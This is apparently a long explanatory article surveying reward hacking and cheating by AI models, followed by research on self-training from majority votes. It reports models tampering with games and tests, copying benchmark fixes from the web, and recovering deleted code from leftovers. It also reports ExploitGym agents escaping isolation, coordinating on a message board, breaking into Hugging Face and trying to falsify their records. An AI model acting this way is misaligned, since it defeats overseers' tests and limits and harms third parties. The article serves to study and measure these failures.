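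Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models an honest option that lowered their score. In a study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe against a computer. The models had a command line, so they could tamper with the game as well as play it. In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss deducted 1. The models could also give up points for a hint that showed the best next move. If a hint deducted 7 points, a win with one hint scored 3. If it deducted 11, that win scored −1, the same as a loss without a hint.

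The researchers recorded whether each model bought a hint or tried to cheat first, then calculated hints as a share of these first choices. In both games, this share fell roughly in line with increases in the price of a hint. The three models almost never bought a hint that cost 11 points, but three weaker models (o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS) often did.

Hints could fall as a share of hints and cheating combined even if the amount of cheating stayed constant. Suppose a model buys a hint in 10 of 20 games and cheats in 4, so hints make up 71 percent of the combined total. If a higher price cuts the hints to 1 and the model still cheats in 4 games, the share falls to 20 percent. But Kroiz and colleagues report that the three models did cheat more as hints became more expensive.

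The models' cheating varied with how many points they lost for taking a hint, which suggests that they were choosing whether to cheat rather than following a fixed habit. Cheating lost them no points, so a model that cared only about its score and expected the cheat to work would never take a hint. But the models often took hints when the deduction was small, so they may have been reluctant to cheat or unsure that it would work. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

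GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. Telling them they had lost, without having them play, had little effect on o3 and a weaker effect on GPT-5 than a real game did. In some games, o3 tried to read the opponent's source code and got only an error message. It learned nothing from the attempt, yet it was more likely to cheat afterwards, which is hard to explain as a weighing of pros and cons.

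Whether GPT-5 cheated also depended partly on chance. When the researchers restarted it 200 times from the same point after a lost practice game, it cheated in 43 of the continuations. In some of those 43, summaries of its reasoning included ethical concerns about cheating before it went ahead. The study took two weeks and used 20 games for each price, so the general trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

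### Measuring and detecting hacks

Researchers often rely on human readers or other language models to decide whether an agent cheated. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting loopholes whose use a simple program could detect. They gave models a mock file system alongside 21 text games, including Wordle, sudoku and negotiation games. Depending on the game, a model could find a file containing the solution, exploit a bug in the rules, read its opponent's instructions, or insert text into what its opponent saw.

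The table shows how often a model used a loophole at least once in a run of three games.

| Planted loophole | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution file | 12.7% | 0% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Bug in the rules | 34.8% | 28% | 36% | 8% |
| Reading opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 2.9% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Changing opponent's input | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0% | 31.4% |
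| Average of the four | 17.2% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 20.2% |

How often a model used one loophole did not reliably predict how often it used another. Gemini rarely exploited bugs but often interfered with its opponent, while Claude did the reverse. Small differences mean little, since each model had only 25 runs with a bug available.

In separate tests, Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games became harder, which agrees with the LeetCode and practice-game results. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Threatening the model with replacement if it lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure.

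Once a model had hacked one game, it almost always hacked later games if it still had the earlier ones in memory. Roth and colleagues take this repetition, and reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, as evidence of intent. Repetition alone could equally be a habit. The researchers acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by mistake.

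Planted loopholes reveal only the hacks that their designers thought of. To find others, developers need detectors that can read the record of an agent's work. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested language models as detectors on 517 such records. Of these, 249 had no hacks, and the rest covered 54 types of hack, from altered tests to misuse of tools. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The results therefore show how well the models detect invented hacks, which may be easier or harder to spot than those that arise in training.

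GPT-5.2 was the best detector available in January 2026. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, was 45 percent when it read one record at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it read records one at a time, but it missed many hacks.

The detectors were much better at identifying the type of hack when it left a visible mark in the code, such as a changed test, than when identifying it depended on the purpose of the work. They often treated a hack as legitimate because the user in the record had accepted the result or the agent had disclosed what it was doing.

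Detecting hacks by comparing answers suits GRPO, which already produces a group of answers to each prompt. But Deshpande and colleagues found that detectors identified hacks less well when a larger share of the group was hacked. A detector that relies on comparison may therefore be least useful after a hack has spread, when few legitimate answers remain in the group.

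## Agents that fetch the answer instead of working it out

An agent can also earn an undeserved reward without tampering with its tests, by using its tools to find a finished answer in a leftover file or on the web and submitting it. The tests pass because the answer is right. As with a right answer reached by bad reasoning, whether this counts as a false positive depends on what the developers wanted. A copied repair is fine if they needed only a repaired program, but not if they wanted the model to practise repairing programs or to find out whether it could.

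### Leftovers from deleted code

Cursor ran into this in 2026 while training Composer 2.5, a later version of the coding model that had learned to break its own tool calls. The model was solving most of its training problems, so Cursor needed harder ones, and it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to make these tasks, called feature deletion. An agent deletes the code for one feature from a working project that has a large set of tests, leaving the rest of the project working. Composer then has to reimplement the feature, and the tests determine its reward.

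Deleting the code didn't remove everything that other programs had derived from it. In one task, a Python type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data, had left a cache file behind. Composer worked out the file's format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which includes its name, its inputs and sometimes the kind of result it returns. In another, it found compiled Java code and converted it back into readable form to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor discovered both workarounds with AI monitoring tools and classes them as reward hacking.

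Composer skipped the work of inferring the missing design from the tests and the surrounding code, which is part of what makes the task difficult. Neither file contained the whole solution, though. A signature shows what a function must accept, but the model still has to write the code inside it. The Java case is also hard to condemn outright, since a programmer using an undocumented library might do the same.

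That skipped work matters because a user who asks for a new feature has no deleted copy of it for the model to find. Suppose that leftovers reveal the answer in 40 of every 100 training tasks, and that the model can write 30 percent of features unaided. If it learns to find the leftovers every time, its success rate in training rises from 30 to 58 percent (it retrieves 40 answers and works out 18 of the other 60), but its success rate on new features stays at 30 percent.

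Retrieval also wastes training tasks. Under a method like GRPO, if all eight attempts at a task retrieve the answer, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing more about writing code from that task.

### Fixes copied from the web

Fetching an answer during testing changes what the score measures, though it doesn't change the model. Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs from public projects, and the fixes are often still online. Another Cursor article, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an AI auditor that read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro problems by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw each problem and the full record of the attempt, but not whether the attempt had passed.

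Opus found the repaired code on the public web in 57 percent of attempts and copied it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it searched the project's saved history for the later change that fixed the bug. Of the attempts that passed, 63 percent had retrieved the fix.

Jain then removed the project histories and blocked internet access, except for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point, so losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, probably explains little of the larger drops.

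Opus 4.8 also appears to have often copied fixes it could have written itself. Retrieved fixes made up 63 percent of its successes, or about 55 points of its 87.1 score, but blocking access to the answers lowered its score by only 14 points. If its other successes were unaffected, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the problems for which it had fetched the answer.

Open access also changed how the models ranked. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored almost 3 points more than Opus 4.6 when both could reach the fixes and about 4.5 points less when neither could, so someone using the open-access scores to choose between them for new work would have picked the weaker model.

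Some agents started looking for a fix after noticing signs that one existed. In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The version of jq on the test machine already had the fix, so the bug did not appear, and the agent inferred that it had already been fixed. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, describes a similar pattern in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says that during training the model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment, and it then tries tricks that might earn more reward there.

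Jain thinks some tests should allow web access. If a test is meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around a real project, looking things up is part of the task. Developers have to decide which ability they want to measure and say which sources the agent could reach.

### How often models try

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied such behaviour in its own cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a flag, a hidden string of letters and numbers. Hacking is allowed, but only within the limits of each task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal by an unintended route. The cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that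 were not the target and probing the evaluation software for leaks.

AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning where available, and mark any action that met the definition. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked how many known cases it missed. None of the tested models was told to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

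| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so it is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

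AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. Cheating often doesn't show in a model's written reasoning. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40 percent of cases. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable. The rates count attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI reads the records behind its published capability scores by hand and knows of no successful cheating that has inflated them.

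AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of its training, including alignment training, have a strong effect. But Jain concluded that newer and more sophisticated models hack far more. AISI counted attempts, while Jain measured how many points a model gained from open access. A stronger model can gain more points from the same number of attempts if more of them succeed. Jain also found generally smaller gains for GPT models, which supports AISI's view that capability alone doesn't determine the behaviour.

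### Three scores for one model

Cheating can make a test result nearly impossible to interpret, as it did when the nonprofit METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in mid-2026. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test uses over 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

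METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

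| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which in effect assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Opus 4.8 could apparently write many of the fixes it copied, so the truth may lie in between. Leaving the attempts out gave METR an enormous range for its estimate, because it then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

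METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

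The most serious case in testing began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks that OpenAI was running on several models in July 2026. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, exchanged advice on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

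The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI took about a week to find out. OpenAI traced the attack to its models on July 20 and announced this the next day.

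OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to steal the test solutions. An outside investigation published on August 26, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found a different main motive. The three investigators examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

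Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target program. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. After that, they worked mostly on making an illegitimate flag look legitimate. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 of the about 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack. Some agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own tool calls, though Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this.

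The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In effect, they had fetched the answers days earlier and spent the rest of the time trying to fool a check that did not exist. That later effort is more like a coding agent tampering with its tests than like looking up an answer.

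OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one earlier rollout, an agent that had to recreate a software package gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Composer 2.5 did a less complete version of this with its leftover files. The main model in the attack was an internal research model, and during a training run that contributed to it, attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common. OpenAI concludes that reinforcing such behaviour may have made the model more likely to use similar methods on ExploitGym. That is plausible, but the evidence is a trend within one run, with no comparison to a model that never received those rewards.

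Difficult tasks and large amounts of computing also contributed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had let the agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and as they used more reasoning, some tried increasingly risky approaches.

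OpenAI had left out protections it uses in its products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Some details of the agents' motives remain uncertain. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. They caught several errors in its analysis and expect that others remain.

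### Unclear rules and impossible tasks

Calling all this cheating may be unfair when nobody has told the model what is prohibited. A programmer asked to restore a missing feature would reasonably look through every file in the project, as Composer did. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and notes that models often described prohibited actions as permitted, perhaps because they misunderstood. METR believes the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and Jain saw more attempts to cheat after telling models to keep working without stopping. Cheating rates therefore depend on the instructions, and comparisons between models are fair only if the instructions are the same.

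The term "reward hacking" avoids this problem because it applies even when no rule was broken. Composer's recovery of the deleted signature counts as reward hacking whether or not anyone had forbidden it.

Agents attacked Hugging Face despite clear rules. The instructions told them to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Some acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. Others refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical", which shows that at least some could recognise the limits from the information they had.

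The objection is stronger when a task is impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. AISI once gave a model an impossible task because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Hard problems made Qwen hack more in the LeetCode experiment, and an impossible task is the extreme case. If the grader rewards only a correct flag, an agent that reports that the task is impossible and stops scores zero, just like one that tries and fails, so only cheating can earn a reward.

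Developers are responsible for setting such tasks and for containing the agents that attempt them. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argue that the Hugging Face attack was fundamentally a security failure, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts the blame from the company to its product. OpenAI's own account supports much of this, since it describes missing safeguards and early warnings that should have led to a faster response. But security failures explain how the agents reached Hugging Face, not why they kept looking for ways to pass a test they could not solve honestly.

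OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If a grader rewarded the model for declaring any task impossible, the model would gain by giving up on tasks it was likely to fail, as with Composer's postponed edits. The grader therefore has to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, and even ExploitGym gives only an estimate of how many of its tasks are impossible.

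## Models trained on their own majority vote

Reference answers and tests take a lot of work to write, and unsolved problems have no known answer to check against. Some researchers therefore let the model supply the label. The model answers each question many times, and the researchers treat the most common answer as correct during training. The reward then depends on the model's own judgement, so a flaw in that judgement is a self-evaluation loophole.

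Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, a program takes the commonest final answer as the label.
3. A solution earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. One reinforcement learning update changes the model, which then moves on to other problems.

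Solutions without a readable final answer don't count in the vote. The method needs no more compute than ordinary RLVR. The votes always come from the current model, so the labels change as it learns. Zuo and colleagues developed almost the same method at the same time and called it test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL.

### Why the vote helps at first

Voting is useful when it picks the right answer more often than a single attempt would. Shafayat and colleagues call this a positive generation-verification gap:

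chance that the chosen answer is right > chance that a single answer is right

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 percent of its attempts and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. In 32 attempts it will give the right answer about 13 times and each wrong one about three times, so the vote is almost always right. Rewarding agreement with the vote then teaches the model to give the right answer more often.

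The vote fails when too many solutions share the same wrong answer. If 20 of the 32 solutions give one wrong answer and the other 12 are right, the average reward is 20/32, or 0.625.

| Answer | Solutions | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| Right | 12 | −0.625 | +0.625 |

On this problem, the vote pushes the model towards the wrong answer exactly as hard as a true label would push it towards the right one. The next vote is then likely to be more lopsided. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe this as a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best possible policy under the current vote gives that answer the probability

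p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, the probability of a wrong answer rises from 62.5 percent to 82, 92 and then 97 percent in three rounds. Real updates are smaller, so the change takes longer. But if the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100 percent whether or not the answer is correct.

Training a model on its own majority vote can help even though the majority is often wrong on hard problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a wrong vote has little influence even on its own problem. Each update combines many problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own solutions account for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on it. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 problems with a wrong majority that the researchers could compare with the true labels. The vote-based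 update still made right answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

The right votes pushed the model in a shared direction, while the wrong ones pushed it in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out. In five models, the average update from votes pointed the same way as the average update from true answers, within measurement error. Randomly reversing up to 30 percent of the true labels preserved that direction, but reversing the same share by a rule based on solution length destroyed it. Random and systematic verifier errors differ in the same way. Wilson and colleagues also found that the match holds only for individual updates, since the model trained on true answers still ended up better than the one trained on votes.

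### One answer to every problem

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of mathematics problems: 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past papers of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 from the DAPO dataset, mostly competition problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another competition, AMC.

At its best, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the starting model's average score, whichever training set it used. On MATH and AIME, the gains were close to those from training on true answers. On DAPO, the self-rewarded model peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the final score of a model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then fell, while the other model kept improving.

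As accuracy collapsed, the reward the model earned from its own votes suddenly rose, and so did its KL divergence from the starting model. After 1,200 steps, it answered every problem with 1, surrounded by unrelated words. Asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then gave 1 as its final answer. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent this. The MATH run also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too.

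Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving a constant answer is an optimal policy for this reward. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it always earns the maximum reward of 1. A model that solved every problem correctly would earn the same reward, but a constant answer is much easier to learn than competition mathematics. Once all 32 answers agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer changes the model.

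Other researchers have reproduced the collapse. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, a 2026 paper on training without labels, Qwen3-1.7B-Base also ended up answering 1 to almost every problem. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 as its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. About 2.4 percent of the problems have 1 as their true answer, so the model was right only when the answer was 1.

A model's reasoning can remain sound after its final answer has become wrong. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained on majority votes. Asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a simplified fraction, the model correctly worked out 109/33, added the two numbers to get 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so the correct working did not count toward the reward.

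### Rewards for confidence

A model can also supply its own reward without voting. Several methods reward it for confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to its own words. A study by He and colleagues compared four such rewards with majority voting by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Accuracy improved at first and later fell, but the methods failed in different ways.

One method scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities of all its words, so the model learned to write solutions that were too short. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word solution scores 0.35 and a hundred-word solution scores about 0.00003. Two other methods rewarded low average uncertainty over the whole solution, and the model lowered that average by padding its solutions with predictable, repeated text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which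 rewards predictions that strongly favour some words over others.

He et al. adjusted four training settings for each method, including the number of solutions per problem and the strength of the KL penalty. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They conclude that the settings determine when a model collapses, not whether it does. That may not hold for every model, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from worked solutions, kept its reward accuracy (how often the vote gave the same reward as the true answer would have) above 80 percent throughout its run.

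To see what training changed, they also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer. But training on a problem the model got wrong could still correct its answers to other problems, which is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the problems affect one another.

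### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues propose choosing which model to train by how late it collapses. Their indicator, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. A model that starts out confident mainly when it is right should collapse later and gain more from ordinary training with true answers.

They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. Models that took longer generally improved more when trained with true answers, and the collapse step predicted those gains at least as well as pass@k, a common measure of whether any of a model's k attempts succeeds. The seven test runs used 1.19 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

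The paper lists the indicator as one that doesn't require correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy means comparing the model's votes with the correct answers. Developers would therefore need answers to the problems in the test run, or another sign of collapse. The test is also small, with seven models and one main benchmark.

### Why more problems make it worse

Training on more problems can cause the collapse. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Training improved results on other tests even with 32 problems chosen because the starting model's majority vote was wrong on almost all of them.

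Training directly on a small test set, without its answers, may therefore be fairly safe. Shafayat and colleagues did this with the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no collapse. They suggest that the model quickly settled on one answer for each problem and then stopped learning. But *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on another small set, AIME 2025, where almost all the votes were wrong. Agreement among the model's answers approached 100 percent, and its accuracy fell to zero.

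Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of the number of problems by the weights that they share. In Ding's simplest model, each of N problems has two possible answers. The model's preference on problem i, measured as log-odds, is

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i affects only that problem, while v affects all of them, like a general tendency to answer 1. The constant λ sets how strongly the shared tendency acts. If the model gives one answer with probability p and votes with three samples, the average push from the vote is

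F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so it always favours the answer that is ahead. With a learning rate η, each preference changes at the rate

(η/N)·F(z_i) + ηλ²·(average of F over all problems)

The first term makes the model more certain of its answer to one problem. It shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes the model towards giving the same answer to every problem, and it doesn't shrink as N grows.

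If the model initially favors each answer on half the problems, the second term starts at zero, but random sampling soon creates a small bias toward one answer across all problems. This bias grows while the model is uncertain, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once it is more certain. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so the bias has more time to grow. If it grows large enough, it overrides the model's preferences on individual problems, and the model gives the same answer to every problem.

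Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which collapse becomes likely:

N_c ≈ 2.64 / (λ²·ln(F*/F(a)))

F* is the largest value of F, about 0.096, and F(a) is the value of F at the model's starting confidence. The 2.64 comes from simulations and depends somewhat on how noisy the training is. With λ at 0.1 and a starting preference of 62 percent for one answer, the formula gives about 510 problems, close to the 536 found in simulations. A starting preference of 73 percent raises the number to about 4,600, and above 79 percent this simple model never collapses.

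Ding then trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version built without a shared tendency never collapsed, and adding a strong shared tendency back made almost every run collapse. This is good evidence that shared weights can cause collapse. But forecasts based on the untrained network were right in 71 percent of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. One setup with almost no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

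Ding did not test a pretrained language model, but the theory fits what others have observed in such models. It would explain why small sets are safer and why uncertain models collapse sooner. It is also compatible with the cancelling errors that Wilson and colleagues measured, since a shared bias can be too small to matter early in training and still grow later.

### What the remedies add from outside

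Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across problems. The small network stopped giving the same answer every time, but its answers then followed another pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance. A remedy therefore has to prevent the constant answer and also keep the answers tied to the problems. Existing remedies differ in how much outside information they use for the second.

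Early stopping uses correct answers to only a small set of problems. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same time, so stopping then preserved most of the gains, but it doesn't let the model improve further.

They also tried taking all the labels from the untrained model and never updating them. Always answering 1 then earns little, because the labels differ from problem to problem and the model can't change them. Training remained stable and reached a similar score, but the labels kept any mistakes from the original votes.

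In a third approach, Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. They chose the problems either by how often the starting model got them right, which requires true answers, or by how large a share of its answers agreed, which doesn't. Both versions avoided collapse for three passes through the data and performed nearly as well as training on the whole set with true answers. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from, and the researchers say that longer training could still cause a collapse.

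*Co-rewarding* describes three ways to label training problems. In the first, another model rewrites each question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. In the second, the label is the majority answer from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes slowly as the original learns. The third combines the two. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

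| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| Own majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Vote on the reworded question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Slowly changing teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
| Both | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords the questions, which brings in some outside help. But a model that answers 1 to everything also answers 1 to a reworded question, and training with reworded questions still collapsed on DAPO. The teacher worked better because the model being trained couldn't immediately change the teacher's labels.

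The teacher's slow updates only delay a collapse. Early in training, the teacher moves about 1 percent of the way towards the current model at each step. At that rate, it would cover half the distance to a model that had stopped changing in about 70 steps. Near the end, it moves only 0.01 percent per step and would need about 6,900 steps. The runs that Zhang and colleagues plot lasted around 300 steps. If the model settled on the same answer to every question, the teacher would eventually learn that answer too, so their results don't rule out a collapse in much longer training.

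*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) relies almost entirely on the model itself. It treats every answer as a possible label and gives more weight to answers with more votes. If even the most common answer has fewer than three of 16 votes, it penalises all the solutions. It also gives less weight to problems on which a frozen copy of the starting model gave inconsistent answers.

In the example with 20 wrong solutions and 12 right ones, suppose the weights are the vote shares, 0.625 and 0.375. The wrong answers' advantage falls from 0.375 to about 0.094, and the right answers' advantage changes from −0.625 to about −0.156. Training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but only a quarter as strongly.

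Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO, and averaged its scores over six benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0 |
| Plain majority vote | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 |
| RESTRAIN without weighting by votes | 37.5 |
| RESTRAIN without the penalty | 42.1 |
| RESTRAIN without the frozen model's weights | 47.7 |
| True answers | 51.4 |

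Weighting the answers by their votes mattered most, and without it training soon collapsed. The frozen model's judgement, the only part the current model can't influence, contributed least.

RESTRAIN came close to training with true answers only in this average. On the four mathematics benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1 and training with true answers 49.0, but RESTRAIN did better on the two science benchmarks. With a second model, RESTRAIN scored 35.8 and training with true answers 39.6. The results were sensitive to the size of the penalty and the number of votes that triggered it, and developers need some true answers to find good values for both. A model that always gave the same answer would still get all the votes and full reward, so the method makes collapse less likely but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

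*Don't Peek at the Answer* uses no outside information. It still rewards agreement but excludes the final answer's words from the update, so training can't directly reinforce writing "1". Accuracy stayed close to that of training with true answers. Excluding those words blocks the easiest way for a model to learn the constant answer, but when the majority is wrong, training can still reinforce the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

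He et al. consider rewards based on external checks more promising for long training runs, because the result of running a program or checking a proof doesn't depend on what the model believes. They also count a model's checks of its own work as external when checking is much easier than solving. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct.

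This worked much better than rewarding confidence. The model's judgements became less accurate around step 200, as it began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. The reward still came from the model's own verdict, though, and with Qwen3-1.7B-Base the method worked with only one of two wordings of the instruction to check the answer. A program that calculates the expression and compares it with the target would give the same verdict with either wording, and training could not change it.

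## Models that grade their own work and report their own success

In the Countdown experiment, the model judged only whether an expression reached its target. Developers would like to use self-grading more widely, because a model can give an opinion on an essay, a proof or a day's programming even without a reference answer. The risk is that the model learns to give itself top marks. Whether that increases its reward depends on how the environment uses the grade.

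### Early self-grading

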